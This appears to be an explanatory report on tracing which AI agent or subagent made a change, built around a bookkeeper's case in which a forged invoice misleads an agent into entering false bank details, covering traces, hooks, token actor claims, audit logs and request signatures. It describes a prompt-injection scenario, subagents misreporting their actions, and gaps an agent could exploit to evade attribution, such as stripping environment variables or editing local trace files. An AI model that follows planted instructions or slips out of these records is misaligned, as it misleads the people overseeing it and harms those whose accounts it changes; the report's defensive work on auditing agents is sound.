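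Windows 365 for Agents relies on isolation for attribution, as does the virtual machine that KOCPC suggested for Codex. With the virtual machine, the person has to remember which agent ran and when, whereas Windows 365 for Agents keeps that record centrally. According to Microsoft, it captures prompts, tool use and outcomes and links them across the company's identity and security products. Every agent also has a designated owner whom an investigator can contact.

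The central record matters more here than on an ordinary desktop because the Cloud PC is reset when the agent returns it. The reset erases everything on the machine, including browser history and temporary files that might have explained the bookkeeper's case. Anything not logged by then is probably lost.

Microsoft makes the strong claim that its own system attributes every action correctly along the whole chain of delegation, from the person's prompt to the agent's work. The claim applies most clearly to activity that Microsoft's services can observe. The documentation describes identities for agents but doesn't specify whether a subagent gets its own. If the orchestrator and both subagents share one identity, the sign-in logs wouldn't identify which of the three acted, just as a process ID on a Mac doesn't.

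### Tracing the 14:07 change

Suppose the records subagent entered the false bank details through the accounting website. The table assumes that someone kept the relevant records and, optimistically, that both companies' agents support each arrangement.

| Arrangement | What the records could establish | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Windows desktop, with a saved injected flag | Software sent the click | All four agent sessions |
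| Shared Mac, with a saved source process ID | The first company's program sent the click | Its orchestrator and two subagents |
| Linux with libei, with a saved sender | The first company's program sent the click | Its orchestrator and two subagents |
| Agent workspace or session container for each company's agent | The first agent's account had the website open at 14:07 | Its orchestrator and two subagents |
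| Windows 365 for Agents, one identity for each company's agent | The first agent had a Cloud PC at 14:07, and its prompts and tool use may be on record | Its orchestrator and two subagents, unless the tool records separate them |
| Windows 365 for Agents, a separate identity for each subagent | The records subagent had its own Cloud PC at 14:07 | The records subagent |

The last arrangement identifies the source of an action most clearly, and Microsoft's design appears to allow it, since many agents can use one pool without sharing an identity. But it would be cumbersome, because the firm would have to create and manage an identity for each subagent, and the agent's developer would have to build the product so that each subagent worked on its own machine. An orchestrator that starts subagents for a few minutes at a time would be hard to run this way.

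For most firms, separating one company's agents from another's is more realistic. The bookkeeper would then know to stop the first company's agent and could let the second company's agent keep matching payments. To find the invoice that misled the first agent, the bookkeeper would still need that agent's own records.

### The login on the website

Separate accounts on the computer do not change what the accounting website records. If the records subagent works in its own Windows account but signs in to the website as the bookkeeper, the audit trail entry for 14:07 still shows the bookkeeper's user ID and "User interface". Microsoft states that agents on Windows 365 for Agents never reuse a person's credentials, but the sign-in it describes goes through Entra. An accounting website with its own usernames and passwords is outside that system, and a firm may give the agent the bookkeeper's password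 to save time.

The investigator then has to match the website's records to the computer's by time. The website records the minute of the change, and the computer's records may show which computer account had the website open. This works when only one account was active on the site. If the bookkeeper was entering receipts at 14:07 while the agent corrected a supplier under the same website login, the time doesn't show which of them made the change. If the website stores network addresses, they might help with a Cloud PC, which connects from a data centre. They would be less useful with agent workspace, where the agent and the person are on the same computer.

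Isolation can help avoid this problem. An agent in a new account or on a newly reset Cloud PC normally starts without the bookkeeper's signed-in websites, so someone has to give it a login before it can use them. If the service permits it, the firm can then create a separate website user for the agent. The website's own log would record the next change of bank details under the agent's name.

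## How an action is tied to one subagent

A separate website login for the first company's agent would narrow the source of the 14:07 change to its orchestrator and two subagents, which the operating system usually can't tell apart. The software that runs them can distinguish them, because it starts each subagent and handles every click it requests. It can log each subagent's start and clicks in a trace, a structured record of the steps in one agent run.

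### From the click back to the request

Claude Code can export traces in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for monitoring software. Each step in a trace, called a span, has its own identifier and usually the identifier of its parent, the span it belongs under. An investigator can therefore start at a click and follow the parent identifiers back to the user's request.

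Each user prompt in Claude Code starts a new top-level span, according to Anthropic. The model calls and tool calls that follow are its children. An orchestrator starts a subagent by calling a tool named Agent, and the subagent's own calls become children of that tool call.

Suppose the bookkeeper's first agent works this way. A simplified trace of the 14:07 change might look like this:

| Span | Parent | Time | Agent | Step |
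|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 14:01 | Orchestrator | Received the bookkeeper's request to process new invoices |
| 2 | 1 | 14:02 | Orchestrator | Started the invoice subagent |
| 3 | 2 | 14:03 | Invoice subagent | Read an invoice with new bank details |
| 4 | 1 | 14:05 | Orchestrator | Started the records subagent |
| 5 | 4 | 14:06 | Records subagent | Typed the new account number |
| 6 | 4 | 14:07 | Records subagent | Clicked "Save" |

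The click is span 6. Its parent is span 4, in which the orchestrator started the records subagent, and the parent of span 4 is the bookkeeper's request. So the records subagent made the click while doing a job the orchestrator gave it.

The forged invoice in span 3 is on a different branch from span 6, so following span 6's parent links does not lead to it. Parent links show which step started which, but not where an agent got its information. To connect the invoice to the click, the investigator needs the text that passed between the agents. A subagent in Claude Code normally starts without the orchestrator's conversation, as Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* explains, so the orchestrator has to put anything the subagent needs in the subagent's instructions. The account number was probably in the instructions the orchestrator wrote in span 4. But some subagents can also message each other,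 and the number may have reached the records subagent that way.

A firm would see much less than this by default. Tracing in Claude Code is a beta feature that someone has to turn on, and even then the spans omit prompt text and tool-call details unless the firm enables them. Without those details, the trace could show that the records subagent used a tool at 14:07, but not which number it typed.

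The trace also ends before it reaches the website. Claude Code can pass a trace's identifier to the commands it runs, to Anthropic's model service and to tools it contacts over the web, but Anthropic doesn't mention passing it along with a browser click. The investigator must still match span 6 to the website's audit trail by time and content.

One job may also produce several traces. Claude Code's subagents run in the background by default and report back in a later turn. If the orchestrator waits for the invoice subagent's report before it starts the records subagent, the two subagents' steps may be in different traces. The investigator would then need the session identifier, which spans carry by default, to find both traces.

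### OpenTelemetry's fields for agents

Parent links come from ordinary software monitoring and work without any mention of AI. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds standard names for details about agents:

| Field | What it contains | When to include it |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | The type of step, such as `invoke_agent` or `execute_tool` | Always |
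| `gen_ai.agent.id` | A unique identifier for the agent | If applicable |
| `gen_ai.agent.name` | A readable name that the application supplies | When available |
| `gen_ai.agent.version` | The agent's version | When available |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | An identifier for the conversation, session or thread | When available |

In the example, spans 2 and 4 would be `invoke_agent` operations and spans 5 and 6 would be `execute_tool` operations.

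Software can follow these conventions and still leave the agent unidentified, because the agent's ID and name are not always required. OpenTelemetry also defines the ID only as the unique identifier of the agent, so a developer could reasonably give every copy of the records subagent the same ID. That ID would identify the design but not which copy clicked. The model provider field is always required, but the monitoring software fills it in with a best guess, which may be wrong when one company resells another's model.

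The names may also change. OpenTelemetry gives all the fields in the table the status "Development", which means they are not yet stable. It has since moved its conventions for generative AI to a separate repository and, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, no longer maintains the old page. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, describes the new repository as still in development. Claude Code uses its own names for many things, such as `claude_code.tool` for a tool call. An investigator with traces from both of the bookkeeper's agents may therefore have to work out which fields correspond.

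### Identifiers in Anthropic's toolkits

Developers can also collect identifiers through hooks, which Claude Code runs at set moments, such as before and after each tool call. The Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents on top of Claude Code, offers them too, along with a stream of the agent's messages. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* and its SDK documentation describe these identifiers:

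| Identifier | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| `session_id` | The session |
| `prompt_id` | The user prompt that the session is working on |
| `agent_id` | The subagent |
| `agent_type` | The kind of subagent, such as "security-reviewer" |
| `tool_use_id` | One tool call |
| `parent_tool_use_id` | The tool call that started the subagent (in the SDK's messages) |

For the click at 14:07, `agent_id` would identify the records subagent, which keeps that ID if the orchestrator resumes it later. The events before and after the click would share a `tool_use_id`, so an investigator could check that Claude Code carried out the click and didn't just receive the request.

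If the orchestrator started three records subagents, all three would have the same `agent_type` but different `agent_id` values. The type can also appear on the main agent's events if someone started the session as a particular kind of agent. Runloop's *Type Alias BaseHookInput*, which reproduces notes from the Claude SDK, therefore advises developers to use `agent_id` to distinguish a subagent's calls from the main agent's.

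Claude Code also saves a trace file for each subagent to the computer's disk, along with a small companion file, as the developer Pearce explains in *Inside the subagent trace file*. The companion file includes the ID of the tool call that started the subagent, which an investigator could not learn from the trace file's location. For exported traces, the setting that turns on tracing also adds the IDs of the subagent and its parent agent to the spans, according to *Claude Code*, a set-up guide from the monitoring company Last9.

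Some toolkits provide less information. VS Code's *Legacy Local hooks reference*, which covers an older set of hooks in Microsoft's code editor, lists a time for every event but makes the session identifier optional. The fields common to all events don't include a subagent identifier, although particular events may add other fields. If two subagents clicked within the same minute, the common fields would not show which subagent made which click.

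### The SARC attribution tuple

None of these identifiers shows what an agent was allowed to do or which rules the software checked before it acted. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes recording both with every action. SARC is a framework for enforcing rules while agents run, and its name stands for state, action space, reward and constraints. Every entry in a SARC trace carries an attribution tuple, a fixed list of six items:

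α = ⟨**P**, planner, executor, tool, auth, C_eval⟩

The entry for the 14:07 click might look like this, with an invented set of permissions and one invented rule:

| Item | Meaning | Entry for 14:07 |
|---|---|---|
| **P** | The call chain, from the original principal to the acting agent | Bookkeeper → orchestrator → records subagent |
| planner | The agent that selected the action | Orchestrator |
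| executor | The agent that called the tool | Records subagent |
| tool | The tool it called | Mouse click |
| auth | The authority shared by everyone in the chain | Edit supplier records |
| C_eval | The constraints the software checked, with the results | "Supplier is already in the books": passed |

Besanson calculates authority as an intersection. If the chain runs from the principal p₀ to the agent pₖ, the last agent's authority is:

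authₖ = authority(p₀) ∩ authority(p₁) ∩ … ∩ authority(pₖ)

Suppose the bookkeeper is allowed to handle invoices, supplier records and payments. The orchestrator may handle invoices and supplier records, and the records subagent may edit supplier and customer records. All three have permission for supplier records only, so the subagent may edit only those on this job. Adding another agent to the chain could narrow this authority but never widen it.

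The accounting website can't enforce that limit, because the bookkeeper's login also allows payments. Besanson requires tools to apply the chain's authority instead of their own, so the software that controls the browser would have to check each action before carrying it out.

An investigator can use the last item to find rules that the software never checked. For example, if the firm requires a phone call to the supplier before anyone changes bank details, and that rule is missing from the list, the investigator would know that the software never checked it.

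### Why the planner and executor are separate

Suppose the orchestrator read the invoice subagent's report and told the records subagent to replace the account number. In that case, the orchestrator planned the change and the records subagent executed it. But if the orchestrator asked only for up-to-date supplier records, and the records subagent decided to replace the number, then the records subagent both planned and executed the change.

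The remedy depends on which agent decided to make the change, even though the click is identical either way. If the orchestrator planned it, stopping the records subagent won't help much, because the orchestrator can start another and give it the same instruction. If the records subagent made the decision, the firm could start by giving it narrower instructions.

Besanson is concerned that when a log records a subagent's work only as "the agent decided", a reader can't tell a delegated decision from an autonomous one. Besanson argues that this distinction determines whether a person has had effective oversight, which the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

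The planner is harder to record than the executor. The software receives each tool call from a particular subagent, so it can record the executor automatically. But someone may have to read the orchestrator's instructions and judge how much they left the subagent to decide before recording the planner. If the orchestrator wrote "update this supplier from the attached invoice", the orchestrator and the subagent arguably both chose to change the bank details, and a field that holds only one name would omit one of them.

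Besanson tested the framework on a simulated purchasing task, where it prevented every violation of its strict rules as long as those rules were specified exactly. The test provides evidence that the software can enforce rules, but little evidence about whether investigators would identify the right agent from the tuples.

### How the chain breaks

Subagents may share one desktop tool, a program that carries out clicks for all of them. If the tool keeps its own log, it may record every click but not which subagent requested it. The developer can prevent this by sending the subagent's or the trace's identifier with each request. But correct labels don't always explain the result. For example, if the invoice subagent selects the bank details field just before the records subagent types a phone number, the number may end up in the bank details field. The trace would correctly attribute the typing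 to the records subagent, whose own steps would show no mistake.

In Claude's SDK, a subagent's intermediate steps stay in its own conversation, and only its final message goes back to the orchestrator. The orchestrator may shorten that message further for the user, so the bookkeeper might read "Updated three supplier records" and never learn that a subagent was involved. Returning only the final message keeps the orchestrator's conversation short, and it doesn't harm attribution if the subagent's full record is kept elsewhere. Besanson's framework therefore attaches each subagent's complete trace beneath the step that started it, and forbids the orchestrator from replacing that trace with a summary.

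Even in a complete trace that names the agent behind each action, many handovers can make it unclear how an action connects to the original principal. Besanson calls this attribution dilution. Storing the trace as a tree helps because a flat list would lose the branches. Audit standards need to define how much of the chain a record must preserve.

Two subagents working in parallel may click in the same second, and a list sorted by time would mix their steps together. Parent links can separate the branches, but they don't show which click came first. Claude Code's events have a counter that orders them within a session, according to the log format of Panther, a security-monitoring company. The counter doesn't cover the second company's agent or the accounting website. If both companies' agents saved changes to the same supplier at 14:07, the investigator would have to compare the values each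 one entered.

When a conversation approaches the limit of what the model can read at once, the software replaces earlier parts with a summary, which developers call compaction. The orchestrator may then no longer have the instructions it gave the records subagent, and if the bookkeeper asks about them, its answer will depend on the summary. The session's identifier stays the same through compaction, according to hookwatch's *Hook Stdin Schema Reference* (2026), the notes of a project that uses Claude Code's hooks. Claude Code also runs hooks just before and after compaction, so a developer could save a copy of the conversation beforehand. That copy may lack the latest messages, because Claude Code writes its transcript file with a delay.

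Some steps never reach the record. By default, an action usually goes ahead even if the hook meant to log it fails, although developers can choose to block the action instead. If Claude Code can't reach the server that collects traces, it discards the data and the agent carries on, normally without an error message. Anthropic explains that Claude Code sends traces every five seconds and loses any unsent data if someone kills the process. A bookkeeper who sees the wrong bank details appear and immediately kills the agent could lose the steps that explain them. Because steps can be missing, the lack of a matching click in the first company's trace would not prove that the second company's agent made the change.

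A trace can lead from a click to the correct subagent and orchestrator but still identify the wrong customer. Claude Code labels its events with the credential it uses to contact Anthropic. If a software supplier runs one agent service for hundreds of bookkeepers, that credential identifies the supplier. The supplier has to add the bookkeeper's identity to each request for the click to be traced to the bookkeeper.

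### Assigned and self-reported identity

An investigator could also ask the agents who made the change. A reply such as "I am the records subagent, and I updated the account" may be wrong, because the model that writes it can make mistakes or follow a forged invoice's instructions about what to report. The software assigns `agent_id` and `tool_use_id` separately, so the model doesn't choose them when it writes a reply.

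A subagent can misreport its actions even when no one is attacking the system. Claude Code can create a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the orchestrator's conversation. If the orchestrator had already edited one supplier's record, the fork would have that edit in its history and could easily describe it as its own work. The orchestrator and the fork would still have different identifiers in the trace.

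Some labels fall between these two kinds. A developer chooses the name "records subagent", so it doesn't depend on what the model writes in a reply, but the developer of another agent could choose the same name. The companion file that Pearce describes contains both kinds of label. The software assigned the identifier of the call that started the subagent, and the orchestrator wrote the short description of the job. The description is evidence of what the orchestrator wanted done, but the subagent may have done something else.

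When a subagent reports back, Claude Code scans its final message for imitations of the special tags that only the surrounding software should produce, and adds a character that stops them from working. It does the same with lines that imitate the start of a new turn in the conversation, which could make a subagent's words look like the user's. The scan doesn't remove or reword anything, or check whether the message is true. If the records subagent wrote that the bookkeeper had approved the new account, the orchestrator would receive that claim unchanged.

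Assigned identifiers are only as trustworthy as the software and computer that store them. An agent that can run commands under the bookkeeper's account may be able to edit trace files saved there, so traces are better evidence if the firm sends them to a server the agent can't change. Administrators can lock the destination in Claude Code's central settings so that individual developers can't redirect the data. Locking the export on there also prevents a settings file inside a project folder from switching it off.

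## How services record the agent and the person it acts for

A trace on the bookkeeper's computer may link the 14:07 click to the records subagent, but the accounting website never receives that trace. What the website can record depends mainly on how the agent signed in.

### Three ways to sign in

An agent can use the person's login, have an account of its own, or present a delegated token. A token is a piece of data that a service accepts in place of a password, and a delegated token names both the agent and the person it acts for. The website's log would differ in each case:

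| Arrangement | Entry for 14:07 | What an investigator still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the bookkeeper's login | Bookkeeper changed the supplier | Whether a person or an agent made the change, and which agent |
| The agent has its own account | Invoice agent changed the supplier | Who gave the agent the task |
| A delegated token names both | Invoice agent changed the supplier for the bookkeeper | Whether the bookkeeper wanted this particular change |

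People already share their logins with agents widely enough to worry the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Back to the Future*, NIST identity specialists Fisher and Galluzzo warn that this practice undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove that someone took an action they later deny. They want agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, all bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them.

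A separate account meets only part of that demand if several agents share it. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns against such sharing. It also tells organisations to block agents from switching into roles reserved for people, because an agent that can switch may have its actions recorded under a human identity again.

An account that names only the agent also allows the confused deputy problem. Suppose a trainee who isn't allowed to change bank details asks an invoice agent that has this permission to change them. The website can identify only the agent, so it allows the change. With a delegated token, the website could also check the trainee's permissions and refuse.

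### Token exchange and the actor claim

The main standard for delegated tokens is an extension of OAuth 2.0, a system that lets people give software limited access to their accounts without handing over a password. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, define how software can trade one token for another. If the accounting website supported it through an API, the bookkeeper's first agent could use it like this:

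1. The bookkeeper signs in and allows the agent to edit supplier records. The orchestrator receives a token that represents the bookkeeper.
2. The orchestrator sends this "subject token" to the authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. It also sends an "actor token" to establish its own identity.
3. The server checks both tokens and its rules on who may act for whom. It then issues a new token with the bookkeeper as the subject and the orchestrator as the actor.
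4. The orchestrator passes the new token to the records subagent, which exchanges it again using an actor token of its own.
5. The subagent sends the resulting token to the website's API with its request to change the supplier. The website checks the token and can write the names in it to the log.

The final token, decoded and shortened, might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "accounting-login",
  "aud": "accounting-api",
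  "scope": "suppliers.write",
  "sub": "bookkeeper",
  "act": {
    "sub": "records-subagent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "orchestrator"
    }
  }
}
```

Each line is a claim, a statement that the server makes about the token. The first two identify the server that issued the token and the service that should accept it, and `scope` sets out what the holder may do. The top-level `sub` identifies the subject, the bookkeeper. The outer `act` (actor) claim identifies the current actor, and the `act` nested inside it identifies the previous one. The `act` claims, read from the inside out, show the order in which the agents received the authority.

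This is delegation because the subagent keeps its own identity and the token shows that it acts for the bookkeeper. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the bookkeeper, so the website can't tell the agent from the person. A company can therefore support token exchange and still produce logs that show only "bookkeeper".

Even a token with a full chain of actors has limits as evidence. Under the standard, a service may use the current actor to decide whether to allow a request, but earlier actors are informational only.

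Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that token exchange also lacks common rules for preserving and checking the chain of actors from one exchange to the next. They propose six variants. These disclose the whole chain, part of it or only the current actor, and each of these three options has a declared and a verified form. Counting the names in a chain can also mislead, because an agent that exchanges its own token twice may appear twice.

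The token also may not show whether the actor is an AI system. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications lack a consistent way to classify actors, so "records-subagent" could be an AI agent or an ordinary script.

A valid token doesn't prove that the named agent sent the request, either. NIST warns that many tokens work for anyone who holds them. If the orchestrator gave its own token to the invoice subagent and skipped the second exchange, the website would record everything that subagent did as the orchestrator's actions. A protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession reduces this risk by tying a token to a secret key, which the sender must prove it holds.

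The permission in the example, `suppliers.write`, covers every supplier, so the token doesn't show that the bookkeeper agreed to change this particular supplier's bank details. The website could ask for approval of each change, but NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without thinking.

### What an agent's identifier refers to

The more specific the name in an actor claim, the more it helps an investigator. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session with Claude 3, along with information that others can consult before they interact with that instance. Chan compares this to aviation, where an ID can identify one Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other 747s. Chan argues that the case for IDs is strongest where a system could have a large effect on the world, for example by making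 financial transactions.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes a less specific identifier that shows only that some agent was involved. It would still have some use, but like a saved injected flag on Windows, it would leave all four agent sessions as candidates at 14:07. The paper also describes unique identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer.

Identifiers can help stop an agent as well as trace it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares them to process IDs, which let an operating system restrict one program and leave the rest running. But attackers could steal an identifier or use one to target a particular agent or its user.

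*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) focuses on the agent's link to a person. It adds agent credentials to OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for signing people in. It separates local identifiers, which distinguish instances within one domain, from global ones, which work across the internet. A service in another domain could use the global identifier to find the agent's home domain, which could confirm that the agent exists.

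OAuth already gives each piece of client software an ID, which South and colleagues treat as a possible local identifier. This ID may be too coarse. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that engineers at a November standards meeting discussed how loosely OAuth has distinguished a piece of software from a running instance of it.

Companies have since built parts of these proposals. Amazon's AgentCore Identity takes a user's token and returns one for the agent that includes the user's details, so the agent never has to use the user's credentials. AWS also describes a custom arrangement for Cognito, its sign-in service, that puts the agent in `sub`, the subject field, and the person in a separate `onBehalfOf` claim. Token exchange normally puts the person in `sub` and the agent in a separate claim. An investigator who searched `sub` for the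 bookkeeper would therefore find the delegated changes under normal token exchange but miss them under the Cognito arrangement.

Payment companies have gone further in recording what the person approved. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which expresses the user's authorisation as a signed mandate tied to the contents of a transaction. Such a mandate is better evidence of consent than a general permission to pay suppliers, but it would not have covered the change at 14:07, because that was an edit to a record and no money moved until later.

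### Records at GitHub, Datadog and Anthropic

GitHub, which hosts software projects, logs its agents' work with the person and the session in separate fields. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, administrators can filter an organisation's log for activity by Copilot, GitHub's AI agent, over the last 180 days. An entry for a proposed code change might contain:

| Field | Example |
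|---|---|
| `action` | `pull_request.create` |
| `actor_is_agent` | `true` |
| `agent_session_id` | An identifier for the session |
| `user` | `octocat`, the person who initiated the event |

If the accounting website kept these fields, the bookkeeper could distinguish two sessions of the same agent. The session field appears only when an agent session produced the event, and GitHub doesn't list a field for a subagent.

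Datadog, which sells monitoring software, also records whether a person was involved. Its *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* defines "interactive" as meaning that a user was present and approved the action, and "autonomous" as meaning that the agent responded to a system trigger. When one of Datadog's agents acts for a user, the agent's details go in the ordinary user field and the person's go in a "delegator" field. The log viewer labels these events as co-authored by the user and the agent. An administrator who searches only the user field for a colleague's ID will miss everything that agents did for that colleague.

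Even for its own chat agent, Datadog records the delegator when actions come from the full page but not yet when they come from the small chat panel. It doesn't distinguish other companies' agents from ordinary use of the keys and tokens they present. The same applies to both of the bookkeeper's agents at the accounting website, since neither comes from the company that runs the log.

Anthropic's workplace agent Claude Tag, now in public beta, takes requests from people in Slack channels and uses its own accounts to act in other connected services. Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done* explains that the agent's actions in those services appear under a service account that the customer created. Code changes name the Claude GitHub App as the author and link to the Slack thread where the work began.

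That link matters because Anthropic keeps no log that lists every task and who asked for it. For a code change, an investigator can follow the link to the conversation. For a change in accounting software, the service's log would show Claude's account, and the investigator might have to search Slack for a request from around the same time. Scheduled work is easier to trace because the administrator's page shows who created each routine.

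### A session identifier in Amazon's log

GitHub and Datadog can label their own agents because they run them. An agent on an engineer's laptop is harder to label, since it often works with the engineer's credentials. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) shows one way to get such an agent's session identifier into CloudTrail, the log of activity in an Amazon cloud account.

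The method relies on agents identifying themselves. When a programming agent starts a command, it sets environment variables, which are small pieces of text that the command can read. Claude Code supplies a session ID this way, and Codex supplies a thread ID. When a command needs Amazon credentials, Steele's program looks for these variables and sends what it finds to an identity server, which puts the details in a signed token. Amazon then copies those details into the log.

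Steele's sample entry records `aidan` as the person, `amp` (a programming tool) as the agent, and the thread in which Amp was working. It also includes the laptop's serial number and a field showing that the evidence came from an environment variable. An investigator could use the thread identifier in Amazon's log to look for the matching conversation without comparing times.

Apple's App Attest, which arrived on the Mac with macOS 27, lets the identity server verify that a request came from an untampered copy of Steele's program, so an agent can't send the server a false answer directly. But the program still relies on the environment variables it reads. Steele acknowledges that a malicious agent could start a command with those variables removed, and the program might then identify the agent as a person.

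The demonstration is also not a finished product. An AI system wrote all the code, and Steele hasn't reviewed it closely. Steele presents it as a way to improve everyday operations, and honest agents that identify themselves may be enough for that purpose.

### What NIST and the IETF have settled

NIST has not yet issued a standard for agent identity. Its work began in February with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The agency received about 650 emailed responses, according to Galluzzo in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). The warning about shared credentials followed in August, in a blog post that sets no formal requirements, though some press coverage treated it as agency guidance.

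Galluzzo said that more respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to replace them. NIST is now looking for baseline requirements, starting with how to identify agents, distinguish them from people and establish delegation.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has a firmer starting point in token exchange, but work on a fuller record is at an early stage. In May, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested a session to consider a new working group. Kühlewind argued that logs, traces and authorisation systems each capture part of what happened but offer no common way to connect a person's intent with the resulting action. The IETF declined the request in July, but Flanagan reports that an AUDIT session took place at its November meeting, IETF 127 in San Francisco.

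One proposal would add a shared trace identifier to the tokens or web requests that pass between agents and services. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of an agent that adds an event to a calendar. The agent's token contains the trace identifier and a list that runs from the user to the agent, while the cryptographic record of delegation stays in the `act` claim. The calendar service keeps its own record of the request, based on what it received and not on what the agent reported.

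With this arrangement, the accounting website's entry and the trace on the bookkeeper's computer would share an identifier. But Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the design can't help when a service refuses to record what happened.

The documents differ a good deal in standing:

| Document | Subject | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Token exchange and the actor claim | Proposed Standard, with IETF consensus |
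| McGuinness | Consistent descriptions of actors | Individual draft, April 2026 |
| Prasad and colleagues | Preserving and checking the chain | Draft, June 2026 |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Connecting records across services | Individual draft, September 2026 |
| NIST's concept paper | Scope of a project on agent identity | Draft, February 2026 |
| NIST's blog post | Advice on credentials and permissions | Blog post, August 2026 |

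The last three IETF documents in the table are drafts, which may change at any time and expire within six months unless someone renews them. Developers who build on them take a risk that doesn't apply to token exchange.

### The signed-in browser

When an agent clicks in the bookkeeper's browser, the browser sends the accounting website the bookkeeper's cookie, not any of these tokens. The cookie is a small piece of data that the website issued at sign-in, and the browser sends it with every request. Even if the records subagent held a valid delegated token when it clicked "Save", the browser would not send it, because nothing in the browser or the website's form calls for it.

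Steele's method has the same gap. It works when a command requests new credentials, but an agent clicking in Amazon's web console would use the browser's existing login.

Even if an agent never sees the password, a website has no way to detect that the agent is using the person's login. Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay* describes a version of the password manager 1Password built for Claude. When Claude reaches a login page, 1Password asks the person for biometric approval and then fills in the credentials without showing them to the model. The approval is some evidence that the person let Claude sign in, but the website receives only the person's login.

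People working on standards know about this gap. When Kühlewind and Birkholz circulated their plans in May, Sweeney (2026), an engineer, asked for guidance on chains where at least one step uses cookies, API keys or other session tokens instead of OAuth. NIST considers consumer services especially difficult because the company running the website has little control over the agent's identity. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, is looking at agent authenticators that would be bound to a user's identity, but NIST describes that work as early.

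Public services face the same difficulty with higher stakes. Singapore has tested a computer-use agent that guided people through a mock application for social assistance. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, rated existing infrastructure strong at authenticating the person who approves an action but only partial at establishing whom an agent acts for. The means to confirm that a specific action is within the agent's authority are still "to be built". She recommended that agents have their own time-limited credentials and never use a citizen's login.

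A website could follow that advice without making agents use an API. Besides offering the agent its own username, it could accept a delegated token once, at sign-in, and link the resulting browser session to both the agent and the bookkeeper. The cookie sent with each later click would then identify both. The agent would need a separate browser profile, because clicks in the bookkeeper's own profile would send the bookkeeper's cookie.

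## How a website can recognise an agent

A username or token for the agent works only if the website and its customer have set one up. The accounting website may also want to recognise agents without one. An agent's operator, the company that runs it, can declare the agent by signing each of its requests. Otherwise, the website can try to infer from the visitor's browser and behaviour that software is in control.

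### Signed requests

Automated visitors have long identified themselves with a "user agent" string, a line of text that describes the browser or program making a request. Anyone can copy that text. A protocol called Web Bot Auth adds a cryptographic signature, which is much harder to fake. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, build the protocol on RFC 9421, an existing standard for signing parts of a web request. It works like this:

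1. The operator creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes at an address on its own website.
2. Before the agent's software requests a page, it signs parts of the request with the private key.
3. The software puts the signature in the request's headers, the lines of information that accompany every web request.
4. The website fetches the public key from the operator's address, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.
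5. If the signature is valid, the website can log the address and decide how to treat the request.

The accounting website might receive these headers (the values are invented and shortened):

```
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://invoice-agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
  created=1791382020;expires=1791382320;
  keyid="pQ7x...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:mK3v...:
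```

`Signature-Agent` gives the address where the website can find the public key. `Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers, here the accounting website's domain and the `Signature-Agent` header. It also states when the signature becomes valid, when it expires, and which key to use. The last header contains the signature itself. A website that receives a request without these headers can refuse it and ask for a signature.

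The protocol is not yet a standard. Meunier and Major's text was still an individual draft in July, and their August revision expires in February 2027.

### What the signature identifies

A valid signature proves that the request came from someone who holds a key listed at the operator's address, but not that the operator is honest or that anyone authorised the request. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that operators also publish a "Signature Agent Card" with the service's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests, though the website would still have to decide whether to believe the card.

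The signature usually identifies the service, not the session or the person. Meunier and Major forbid keys tied to a specific individual and recommend that each key represent a role, a company or an automated service. If both of the bookkeeper's agents signed their requests, the website could tell the first company's agent from the second's, which it can't do now from its audit trail. The orchestrator and its two subagents would probably share one key with the agents of all the first company's other customers.

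A signature can also cover very little of the request. In the example, it covers only the domain and the operator's address, so anyone who observed the request could reuse the signature on the same website, for a different page and with different content, until it expired. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. It also allows the agent to add a single-use number and to sign the page address and a digest (a short code calculated from the request's content). For the change at 14:07, only the digest would tie the signature to the new bank details.

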